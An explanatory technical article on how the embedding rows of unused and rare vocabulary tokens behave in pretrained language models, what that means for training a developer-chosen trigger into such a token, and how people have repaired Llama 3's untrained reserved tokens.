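# Training a trigger into an unused or rare vocabulary token: how the embedding behaves and what side effects follow

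## What is an unused token, and why do models have them?

A large language model processes text as tokens. Each token is a word, a fragment of a word, a single byte or a control marker, and has its own number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most tokens in the vocabulary appear often in the model's training data. A token that never appears there is called unused, and one that appears too rarely for the model to learn to handle it is called under-trained.

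Unused tokens appeal to people who adapt a finished model because they can serve as triggers, which are tokens whose presence in the prompt switches on a chosen behaviour. For example, a developer who wants a model to answer only in code when a certain signal is present can use an unused token as the signal and train the model to respond to it. The developer hopes everything else about the model will stay the same. Whether it does depends on what happens to the token between the prompt and the answer.

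### From text to probabilities

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens and replaces each one with its number. The model uses that number to look up a row in a matrix. This row, called the token's input row, is a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The model receives only this vector, not the token's spelling.

The input rows of the whole prompt then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier positions into later ones (called attention), then transforms the vector at each position separately. The stack's output at the last position is the final hidden state, a vector h.

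To predict the next token, the model compares h with another set of vectors, one for each vocabulary entry. These are the output rows, and the matrix that holds them is the output head, which engineers often call the LM head. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The sum, h·u_i for the output row u_i of token i, is that token's logit. A dot product equals the two vectors' lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, as Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, points out, so a token scores high when its output row is long and points the same way as h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

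p_i = exp(h·u_i) / Σ_j exp(h·u_j)

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising only the third logit, from 0 to 2, increases the third token's probability to 42% and reduces the first token's from 67% to 42%, because the denominator sums over the entire vocabulary. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that sum covers 201,088 tokens, including ones that no user has ever typed, and each token has an output row of 2,880 numbers.

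Some models have tied embeddings, meaning that they use one matrix for both input and output, so a token's input row and output row are the same vector. Tying makes a model smaller. The output head of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 256,000 rows of 2,304 numbers, or about 590 million numbers, and tying saves a second matrix of that size. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, and those with 8, 14 and 32 billion do not, according to *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 models tie them at every size from 1 to 27 billion. Tying makes a large difference for a trigger because any change to how the model reads the token also changes the token's own score, while in an untied model a developer can change the first without the second.

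### Why an unused token looks like a good trigger

An ordinary word makes a poor trigger because it already has a meaning, which training would have to overwrite or work around. People also type ordinary words for other reasons, which would trigger the behaviour by accident. An unused token seems to avoid both problems.

Having unused tokens also spares the developer from enlarging the vocabulary, which can be risky. A new token needs new rows, and common software fills them with small random numbers. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, a note on the site of Stanford's language-processing group, describes how the model can then put a probability of nearly 1 on the new word after almost any text and generate nothing else. This can happen because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so pretraining can leave the logits of all real tokens far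 below zero without harm. A new row of tiny numbers gives a logit near zero, which is then the highest. If 100,000 existing tokens all had logits of −20, a new token with a logit of 0 would get 99.98% of the probability.

Developers provide for this demand with reserved tokens, which are unused tokens left in the vocabulary for later fine-tuning. In *How to use the special reserved tokens*, a forum thread about Meta's Llama 3, Maghoumi quotes a GitHub reply explaining that these tokens exist "to support more use-cases without requiring vocab resize". Maghoumi wanted to use two of them to mark the start and end of a passage in the model's output, so that a program could find it. The fine-tuning method was QLoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights frozen. The model never produced the reserved tokens, only a garbled character in place of each. This is weak evidence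 because it comes from one user, but frozen output rows would explain the result. In another thread, *Changing Reserve token names*, a user proposes renaming reserved tokens as labels for a classification task. Someone approves in principle but warns that the token's vector probably has "either no semantic meaning" or a wrong one.

Plans to train a trigger into an unused token usually rest on the blank-slot assumption, which is that pretraining left the token's embedding row at its initial value. The row would then be empty, and writing a trigger into it would disturb nothing. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) state the first part explicitly. They put three unused tokens into each of their small test models and reason that, since these tokens never appear in the training set, their embeddings "do not change during training".

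There is good reason to doubt that the vectors of unused tokens keep their random starting values. Chizhov and colleagues measured their models with software by Land and Bartolo (2024). But Land and Bartolo write in *Fishing for Magikarp* that every training step moves the output rows of unused tokens, because every output row takes part in every prediction. Lazić and colleagues also found that the vectors of the deliberately unused tokens in Gemma 3 resemble one another far more than those of ordinary tokens do, a similarity that untouched random vectors would not show.

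### Where unused and rare tokens come from

Reserved tokens are the simplest case. Gemma 3 has 99 of them in a vocabulary of 262,144, and AI21's Jamba v0.1 has 1,542 control tokens that were never used in training. But Land and Bartolo repeatedly found that supposedly unused control tokens, such as the one that stands for a masked word, had occurred in training. They suspect that the training data included code repositories and guides about language models that write these tokens as plain text, and that the tokenizer converted this text into the control tokens.

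Most other cases arise because developers build the tokenizer before training the model, usually from a smaller sample of text. The usual method is byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the sample into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. A string that is frequent in the sample therefore gets a token even if it never appears in the model's training data.

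The effect is clearest when one model reuses another's tokenizer. The tokenizer of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has a token for the Reddit user name "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front. GPT-J and Phi-2 use the same tokenizer but were trained on different data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed the token as under-trained in both of them, though not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 give a cleaner comparison. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B trained its tokenizer and model on the same collection of text, and the model had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 178.

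A single file can be enough to put a useless token in the vocabulary. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for programming, contains a long token made of placeholder Latin without spaces, including a typo ("ipum" for "ipsum"). Land and Bartolo traced it to one document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be. Chizhov and colleagues add that the vocabulary also contains the shorter pieces the tokenizer built this token from, many of them just as useless.

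Those pieces are one example of the tokens left over when byte-pair encoding builds longer ones. It keeps every intermediate token, so "includ" remains in Qwen's vocabulary even though "include", "including" and "includes" now cover nearly all its uses. Sun and colleagues estimate that such leftovers make up about 10% of the tokens in some widely used tokenizers. Their test starts from the ratio R = F1 / (F1 + F2), where F1 is how often the token appears on its own in the final tokenized text and F2 is how often the longer tokens built from it appear. A low ratio alone would also flag useful stems and prefixes such as "re", which combine with almost anything, so the test requires that the candidate have only a narrow set of neighbours on at least one side. Qwen's leftovers also include the first three characters of a four-character Chinese idiom, which mean nothing by themselves.

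UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores each character as one to four bytes and never uses the byte values 0xF5 to 0xFF. Many vocabularies still include tokens for these bytes.

Other tokens are unreachable, meaning that the tokenizer never produces them from any text. This is easy to check by converting a token to its string, tokenizing the string, and seeing whether the same token ID comes back. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 emoji tokens that failed this check, all added by hand and clearly untrained. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) shows for many languages that adding tokens from an independently trained tokenizer creates more unreachable tokens than continuing to train the original tokenizer does. Tokens that are unreachable now may still have been used in training. OLMo's tokenizer has over 200 unreachable tokens for runs of spaces and line breaks, and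 many of them occurred in the training data, partly because a software library changed between versions.

Finally, a model may have more rows than its tokenizer has tokens, because developers round the matrices up to a size that suits the hardware. GPT-J has 50,400 rows for a tokenizer with 50,257 entries, which leaves 143 padding rows that match no token. No text can be tokenized to these rows unless someone edits the tokenizer.

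For a trigger, the important distinction is between tokens that never occur and tokens that rarely occur. Padding rows and impossible bytes won't appear by accident, and neither will reserved tokens as long as the tokenizer doesn't build them from user text. Merge leftovers can, because they occur in misspellings and sometimes in correct English. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, "corruptions" splits into "cor" and the leftover "ruptions", so a trigger on "ruptions" would fire in an essay on politics that mentioned "corruptions".

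### How many there are

Land and Bartolo carried out the first broad census in 2024. For each model, they ranked the vocabulary by a score computed from the tokens' vectors, took the most suspicious 2%, and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The table gives a selection of their counts, with the last column calculated by simple division.

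| Model | Vocabulary | Embeddings | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | untied | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | untied | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | untied | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | untied | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | tied | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

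These counts are lower bounds because the census left out unreachable tokens and incomplete byte sequences, which are awkward to put in a prompt. The 2% cutoff seems to have missed few tokens. When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, the total rose only to 191. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, yet the smaller one fails on four times as many tokens. The census counts tokens that a given model cannot repeat, which depends on the model as well as on how often each token occurred.

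Newer models still have this problem. Miyashita, using only the output head of gpt-oss-120b, recovered a Chinese token already notorious among users for causing odd behaviour. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and labelled a token a "glitch" if the model failed at any of the three. By that standard, 36,045 of the 262,144 tokens in Gemma 4 31B are glitches (13.75%), as are 29,451 of 248,320 in Qwen3.8-27B (11.86%) and 20,444 of 154,880 in GLM-4.7-Flash (13.2%).

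Tang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as the Llama 3 8B in Land and Bartolo's earlier census. Even counting only failures to repeat a token, they found 11,733 bad tokens, about twenty times the 556 that Land and Bartolo had confirmed. Most of that gap must come from the stricter test rather than from any deterioration since 2024. Tang and colleagues required one exact answer to one prompt, whereas the earlier test required only a 1% probability on any of several prompts. The count also depends on model size, since by the three-task standard the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fails on 15,878 tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model on 22,026. These counts don't show how many of the tokens were truly absent from training, which outsiders can check directly only for models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training data.

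## What does pretraining do to the vectors of tokens it never shows?

At each of hundreds of thousands of pretraining steps, the model predicts the next token at many positions in a batch of text. The loss at each position is −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gave to the token t that came next. The training software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each number in the model, and an optimizer uses it to adjust every number slightly to lower the loss. In an untied model, a token that never appears in the text gets no gradient on its input row, but its output row gets a new gradient at every step.

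### The input row depends on weight decay

The input embedding of a token that never appears in training doesn't affect any prediction, so its gradient is exactly zero throughout. Adam, the optimizer used for most language models, doesn't change a weight whose gradient has always been zero. Only weight decay can change the embedding, because it shrinks weights slightly at every step regardless of the data.

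In its usual form, weight decay multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99997. Over 500,000 steps, this compounds to about exp(−15), or 0.0000003, which leaves practically nothing of the row's random starting numbers. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which weakens the decay. If the rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, as in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025), it averages about 55% of the peak, and the row still shrinks by a factor of exp(−8.25), to about 1/3,800 of its starting length.

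Land and Bartolo found that developers handle weight decay in three different ways. OLMo v1 had no weight decay, so an absent token's input row did not change during training. OLMo v1.7 applied decay to its embeddings, and the input rows of its untrained tokens have lengths near zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two model families from EleutherAI, apply decay only to weights used in the current prediction. An absent token's row is never used, so it keeps its starting value, which is small but not zero.

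The blank-slot assumption is therefore literally true for the input rows of some models. It is false for OLMo v1.7, although its near-zero rows contain no more information from the training data than random ones would. Someone adapting a model often can't look up which case applies because, as Land and Bartolo note, developers rarely document exactly how they applied the decay.

### The output row moves at every step

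The output row has a different fate because softmax involves every row in every prediction. Written out in full, the loss at one position is

L = −h·u_t + log Σ_j exp(h·u_j)

where h is the final hidden state and u_j is the output row of token j. To get the gradient for the row u_i, differentiate each term. The first gives −h if i is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The second gives exp(h·u_i) / Σ_j exp(h·u_j) times h, which is p_i·h. So the gradient is (p_i − 1)·h for the correct token and p_i·h for every other token. The optimizer moves against the gradient, which pulls the correct token's row towards h and pushes all other rows away from it, each in proportion to the probability its token received.

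In the toy vocabulary from earlier, the three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first token is correct, plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, moves the first row by +0.33·h, the second by −0.24·h and the third by −0.09·h, all multiplied by the learning rate. The moves always add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

An unused token is never the correct one, so its row only ever gets pushed. After many steps of plain gradient descent, the row equals

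starting value − η × (sum over all predictions of p_i·h)

The hidden states in that sum vary with context, but their average isn't zero. The varying parts largely cancel out while the average accumulates, so the row drifts away from the model's average hidden state. Other unused rows drift the same way, because their updates use the same hidden states and their tokens receive similarly small probabilities. Over time this shared drift outweighs their random initial differences, and the rows end up pointing in roughly the same direction. If the developer also applies weight decay to the output rows, the starting values shrink by the same exp(−15) as before, leaving little but the shared drift. This fits the unusual similarity that Lazić and colleagues found among the unused tokens of Gemma 3.

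Training moves the hidden state as well. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is Σ_j p_j·u_j − u_t, so each step moves h towards the correct token's row and away from the probability-weighted average of all rows. Land and Bartolo suggest that the movements of the rows and the hidden state together produce a constant vector, present in the hidden states and, with its sign reversed, in the rows of tokens that are never correct. Their dot product is then a large negative number in any context, which keeps these tokens' probabilities very low. On this account, an unused output row has had more consistent training than many rows of real words.

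### Why the push continues when the probability is already tiny

The factor p_i seems to limit the drift. Once an unused token's probability is one in a million, plain gradient descent moves its row by only a millionth of h per prediction. If h stayed fixed, the probability would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so each tenfold drop would take about ten times as much training as all the training before it.

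Adam removes most of this slowdown. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient (the "second moment"), and it moves the parameter by η·m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When a token's probability falls by a factor of 1,000, m and √v both fall by about the same factor, so their ratio hardly changes. The row keeps moving at nearly the same speed until its gradients are about as small as ε, typically 0.00000001.

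Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk worked out that under plain gradient descent, the updates to all the output rows add up to zero, so the average row stays fixed throughout training. This is not true under Adam, which rescales each row's update separately. When they measured v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, it was roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. The step multiplier therefore grows as one over the square root of the frequency, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another gets a multiplier about 100 times larger. Adam thus magnifies the pushes on rare tokens' rows far more than the pulls on common tokens' rows, and the average row drifts away from the origin.

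They tested this with Coupled Adam, a modified optimizer that replaces the separate values of v with their average over the vocabulary. They trained pairs of models that differed only in this change and, at the smallest size, also tried plain gradient descent with momentum for the embeddings. In the table, "shift" is the length of the average row divided by the average length of a row. It would be 1 if all rows were identical and near 0 if they pointed evenly in all directions. "Isotropy" increases as the rows spread more evenly and is 1 for an even spread.

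| Parameters and training tokens | Optimizer for the embeddings | Shift | Isotropy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | Adam | 0.82 | 0.10 | 3.03 |
| 125 million, 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.83 | 2.97 |
| 125 million, 20 billion | Gradient descent | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.00 |
| 760 million, 20 billion | Adam | 0.73 | 0.28 | 2.68 |
| 760 million, 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.01 | 0.94 | 2.65 |
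| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Adam | 0.41 | 0.34 | 2.131 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.65 | 2.129 |

This is good evidence that Adam's rescaling causes most of the shift, because changing only the rescaling nearly eliminates it in the small models, each of which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained three times. The shift also grows with training. For the smallest model under ordinary Adam, it was 0.67 after 5 billion tokens, 0.75 after 10 billion and 0.82 after 20 billion. The larger models had one run each, and some shift remained under Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tentatively attribute the remaining shift to tied embeddings. All their models had tied embeddings, and none had weight decay on the embeddings, so the exact figures may not hold for other designs. The figures also describe the whole vocabulary, with no separate results for unused tokens.

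The benefit to the model itself was small. With the amount of data usually considered efficient for their size, the large models had a slightly higher loss under Coupled Adam than under Adam, but with four times as much data their loss was slightly lower. Developers had little reason to notice the drift in ordinary use.

The drift can also go unnoticed because a shift shared by all output rows doesn't affect the model's predictions. If every row moves by the same vector c, every logit changes by the same amount, h·c, and softmax gives the same probabilities as before. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) therefore subtracted the average row from all rows after each training step. This leaves the predictions unchanged but keeps the logits smaller, which reduces rounding errors. In their largest untied model, with 221 million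 parameters, a score for how much a poorly chosen learning rate harms training fell from 0.412 to 0.061. They link the problem to the output embeddings, and it arose whether or not these were tied to the input embeddings.

For a single unused token, then, the distance its row has moved from the origin matters less than its position relative to all the other rows. That position can differ between model families. Google's Gemma 2 passes each logit l through 30·tanh(l/30), so no token's logit can fall below −30. Another common safeguard, z-loss, adds a penalty based on the sum of the exponentiated logits. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop one token's logit from becoming extremely negative, so with z-loss alone, an unused token's logit can keep falling. The same push resumes after pretraining in any fine-tuning that trains the output head.

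### With tied embeddings, the model reads the pushed vector

In a tied model, a token's single vector receives the sum of the input-side and output-side gradients. For an absent token, the input-side gradient is zero, and the output-side push shapes the vector to make the token improbable. If someone later puts the token in a prompt, the model uses that vector as input. Gemma 3 ties its embeddings, so this applies to all its reserved tokens, and the blank-slot assumption fails for them on the input side too.

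The output side also dominates a tied matrix for tokens that do appear in training. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. Because separately trained models arrange their vector spaces differently, they first fitted a linear map to align the matrices, then averaged the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The tied matrix matched the untied output matrix at 0.719 and the untied input matrix at 0.525. When they allowed only rotations, the gap was wider, at 0.669 against 0.420. A second pair, the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B, gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

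The cause seems to be that the output matrix gets a stronger gradient early in training. By step 20,000 in the untied OLMo-1B, the output rows had an average cosine similarity of about 0.56 with their starting values, while the input rows were still at 0.87. In a tied OLMo-1B that the team trained from scratch, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix during the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. For a token that never occurs in the text, all of the gradient comes from the output side by definition.

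They also tested the cause more directly by multiplying the gradients from the input side by five. In 10,000-step training runs, this raised the match with the untied input matrix from 0.216 to 0.222 and lowered the match with the untied output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are tiny, and each setting had only one run. The main comparison is also weakened by the two OLMo-1B models having been trained on different versions of their data. Still, the second pair of models shows the same pattern, and the gradient formula predicts it.

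### Tokens that appear now and then

Unlike an absent token, a rare token occasionally has its output row pulled towards a hidden state, and its input row occasionally gets a gradient. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of the balance between pull and push. They trained a small six-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and divided its vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) tokens. In plots from early in training, the rare tokens broke away from the rest first, and the other groups followed.

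Yu and colleagues froze the rare tokens' vectors at their starting values to test whether the rare tokens were causing the others to move. Isotropy over the whole vocabulary rose from 0.293 to 0.739. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) improved slightly on the frequent tokens, from 16.58 to 16.48. On the rare tokens it rose from 814 to 3,018, because the model could no longer learn their vectors.

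They then divided a rare row's gradient into three parts: the pull when the token is correct, the push when a more common token is correct, and the push when another rare token is correct. Switching off the push from common tokens changed isotropy substantially and cut perplexity on rare tokens to roughly a tenth of its previous value, while switching off only the push from other rare tokens had little effect on isotropy.

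Adaptive gradient gating keeps the pull on a rare token's vector and multiplies the harmful push by the average number of times the token has recently appeared per training step. In the main test, this lowered the perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75 and left the overall perplexity at 15.51. The number of different rare tokens in the model's generated text rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in the human text. The multiplier is zero for a token with no recent appearances, so the method, unlike ordinary Adam training, would keep an unused row close to its starting value, as the blank-slot assumption requires.

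These experiments are old and small by current standards, and they don't explain why such a weak push has such a large effect. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk later explained this by describing how Adam enlarges the update steps for rare tokens.

The same enlargement affects input rows. Suppose a token appears once after a long absence, and Adam uses the settings from the Coupled Adam experiments, which average the gradient over roughly 10 steps and its square over roughly 20. The row starts to move at once, and the running average of the gradient keeps it moving for a few dozen steps. In total, each number in the row moves by nearly six times the learning rate, almost regardless of how large the gradient was. One odd document can therefore noticeably change a row that had been still for weeks.

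Rare tokens' vectors also tend to be less settled in real models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked each token's embedding across the saved checkpoints of several models, excluding early training, and measured its distance from its own average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so rarer tokens tended to stray further. In two sizes of EuroBERT, which learns to fill in masked words, the correlations were weaker, at about −0.2 and 0.1. The trend can't continue down to a frequency of zero in an untied model, because an absent token's input row either stays still or shrinks smoothly.

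### Do rare tokens cause the clustering, or does attention?

The crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions is called anisotropy, and researchers disagree about its cause. The older view, which goes back to Gao and colleagues in 2019, is that it comes from rare and unused tokens. The freezing experiments and Coupled Adam both support this view.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare tokens can't fully explain why vectors cluster. They found strong clustering in at least one layer of each model they tested that reads characters or bytes, even though such models have no long list of rare word fragments. Clustering seemed even stronger in the models that both read and predict characters or bytes. It also appeared in every layer of the speech transformers and in at least some layers of most image transformers,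 but not in most image models built on convolutions instead of attention.

Godey and colleagues also experimented with attention directly. They added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer with random weights, to imitate a common drift. Lengthening this vector made attention sharper, meaning that each position put more of its weight on a few others. In checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the vectors that attention compares with one another also drifted along a common axis while attention sharpened. The researchers conclude that training favours sharp attention and that clustering comes with it.

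The byte-level evidence has a gap, because a byte vocabulary can also contain unused entries, such as the values that UTF-8 never produces. The speech and image results don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence. But the two camps' measurements partly differ, since Godey and colleagues measured hidden states inside the network and the Coupled Adam experiments measured the rows of the embedding matrix. Attention could well cluster the hidden states while the optimizer shifts the embedding rows. Coupled Adam left attention unchanged and still removed nearly all of the shift in the small models' rows, so attention alone can't account for that shift. Lopardo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Machina and Mercer, which found less clustering in the untied Pythia models than in tied ones. Bernas and colleagues offer another explanation based on the geometry of language data, in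 which training strengthens a few directions along which the model's activations already tend to lie.

The dispute matters less for unused tokens, because the gradient p_i·h applies whatever made the hidden states cluster. If attention does make them cluster, the two explanations would reinforce each other, since the average hidden state would be larger and the gradient updates would cancel less. The unused rows should then share a direction even more strongly.

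### How the weights reveal an under-trained token

Pretraining leaves regular marks on these vectors, so anyone with a model's weights can look for them without the training data. Land and Bartolo based their census on two measurements.

For untied models, they used the length of the input row. This works best where weight decay has shrunk untouched rows towards zero. In such a model, occasional gradients lengthen a row while decay constantly shrinks it, and the row's length reflects the balance between them. With the step sizes worked out above and a learning rate of 0.0003, one appearance moves each number in the row by up to about 0.0018. If every move were in the same direction, a token that appeared every 1,000 steps would settle at about 0.06 per number, and one that appeared every 10,000 steps at about 0.007. Real gradients vary in direction, so these are upper estimates, but they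 show why the length could track frequency so closely.

The second measurement uses the direction that unused output rows share. It averages the output rows of some tokens that are certainly unused, such as padding rows or impossible bytes, to get a reference vector, then computes 1 minus the cosine between this vector and every other row. The closer the result is to zero, the more a token looks like the unused ones. This works for tied models too, but someone has to supply the reference tokens by hand.

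Land and Bartolo could test their measurements directly on OLMo v1.7 7B because its developers could say how often each token occurred in training. The measurements correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude. They also predicted which tokens would fail the repetition test. Whichever measurement was used, the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary contained over 90% of the tokens that failed.

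They worried that a drift common to all rows might distort the second measurement, particularly in Gemma, whose rows are all very similar, so they repeated it after subtracting the average row and again after removing the strongest common direction. For Gemma 2B, the number of confirmed tokens was 3,161 without correction, 3,310 with the first correction and 2,889 with the second. For Gemma 7B, it hardly changed. Neither correction helped consistently across models, so they kept the uncorrected measurement.

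Row length is a much less reliable guide in other designs. In OLMo v1, which had no weight decay, Land and Bartolo had to rely on output rows. In tied models, length can even mislead. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found a negative correlation between row length and frequency in every model they trained with ordinary Adam, so a short row in those models does not indicate a rare token. In the tied OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens.

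The two measurements can also give different results for the same token without either being wrong. A marker that opens every document is a frequent input but never the correct next token, so its input row is thoroughly trained while its output row is trained like that of an unused token. For example, Jamba's start-of-text marker is the only one of the model's control tokens with clear signs of training, yet the highest probability Land and Bartolo could get the model to assign it was about one in 100 million.

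## What does an untrained token do when it appears in a prompt?

When an unused token appears in a prompt, the model looks up the token's input row and passes it to the first layer like any other row. Depending on how the developer trained the model, that row may be close to zero, small and random, or, with tied embeddings, shaped by the training updates it received as an output row. In every case, even if the row is all zeros, the token occupies a position and changes what the model computes at later positions.

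### A zero vector still gets a share of attention

An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then scores each position against itself and every earlier position by taking the dot product of the first position's query with the other's key and dividing by a constant. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Llama 3 adds no constant terms in the three matrix multiplications, so a zero vector produces a query, key and value of zero.

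A zero key scores 0 against every query, but softmax turns a score of 0 into exp(0) = 1, so the key still gets some attention. Suppose a word attends to two earlier words with scores of 2 and 1, which give weights of 73% and 27%. If the prompt also contains a zero vector, the weights become 67% and 24%, and the zero vector gets the other 9%. Its value is zero, so the word receives a weaker update from its context. If the real words scored −2 and −3 instead, the zero vector would get 84%.

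To hide a position completely, software masks it by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which makes the exponential of the score 0. An untrained token can safely serve as padding, the filler that brings short training examples up to a common length, because padding is masked. *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (Han, 2024) describes how the fine-tuning software Unsloth picks an untrained token for this purpose. A trigger can't be masked, because the model has to read it.

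An unused token with a zero embedding row produces a zero query, which makes every attention score at its position 0. The first attention step therefore gives equal weight to everything in the prompt so far. The row itself contributes nothing, so the position ends up holding a plain average of the context's values, which later layers process as they would a word. The model can't distinguish between tokens with zero rows until training makes those rows different.

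### Normalisation can bring a small vector up to full size

Most current models rescale the vector at each position before each attention step and before each MLP, the part of a layer that transforms every position separately. Llama 3 uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

y_k = g_k·x_k / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here g_k is a learned scale, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero (0.00001 in Llama 3). The table leaves out g_k and assumes that all entries of the row are the same size. Its last column gives 1/√(mean(x²) + ε), the largest factor by which the normalisation can multiply a gradient passing back to the row.

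| Size of each entry | Size after RMSNorm | Largest gradient multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 302 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 316 |
| 0 | 0 | 316 |

After normalisation, a row with entries of 0.01 is nearly full size. An untrained random row of that size therefore enters attention about as strongly as a real word's row, but its direction is meaningless. The normalised vector becomes small only when the entries are well below √ε (about 0.003).

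The gradient on a zero row is only about three times larger than on a row with entries of 0.01, because the multiplier is 316 for the zero row and 95 for the other. Adam cancels most differences in gradient size, but the same step still affects the two rows differently. With a learning rate of 0.0002, a common choice for fine-tuning, Adam's first step moves each number by about 0.0002. That changes a row with entries of 0.01 by 2%, but it sets the whole direction of a zero row. About 16 steps in the same direction would bring the zero row's normalised size to 0.7. The first few batches can thus turn a token that contributes almost nothing into a strong input whose direction depends on what was in those batches.

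All of this follows from the formulas and is not a measurement. The observations come mainly from people who fine-tuned Llama 3.

### The reserved tokens of Llama 3

Meta released Llama 3 as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruct model, trained further on conversations. According to Unsloth, the base model's untrained tokens are the 251 reserved tokens, the end-of-turn marker and the two markers that enclose the speaker's role. The last three appear throughout conversations in the instruct model's format, so the instruct model has learned them. Anyone who fine-tunes the base model on text in that format puts untrained tokens into every example.

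According to Unsloth, the gradients then become NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined operation such as infinity times zero. A NaN usually ruins a training run because it spreads to every weight the optimizer updates with it. Unsloth credits a user called Geronimo with noticing the problem first. In *Llama-3-8B-fixed-special-embedding*, a repaired copy of the 8-billion-parameter base model, imone writes more cautiously that the zero weights "might cause NaN gradients".

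The 70-billion-parameter base model seems to be less affected. A developer who published repaired versions of both sizes found that over 200 special tokens in the smaller model had rows of all zeros, while the same rows in the larger model had values between 0 and 0.0001. The developer had not seen the same problem with the larger model and warned that repairing it might do more harm than good. Weight decay could explain the difference, since it shrinks rows more slowly at the lower learning rates that developers often use for larger models.

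In AI Engineer's transcript of the talk, Han says that the Llama 3 team made some of the rows zero on purpose. The zeros alone don't show this, because weight decay would also produce them. Meta doesn't seem to have explained the zeros. Maghoumi found no official documentation on using the reserved tokens, and the closest thing to an authoritative statement is a note in PyTorch's documentation that the base model's extra special tokens "are untrained".

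The usual repair is to set each untrained row to the mean of the trained rows. For the three conversation markers, imone does this in both the input and output matrices, using the mean of the first 128,000 rows, which leaves out the special tokens. Han warns against averaging over the whole vocabulary because the zero rows would pull the mean towards zero. In his example, 10,000 untrained tokens would shrink a mean over Llama 3's 128,256 rows by 8%. Unsloth counted 287 untrained tokens in the actual model, which would shrink the mean by only 0.2%, so the warning is correct but hardly matters here. *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds* instead copies the special tokens' rows from the instruct model. According to its description, this should lead to "less glossolalia", or babbling, when these markers appear in the base model's input.

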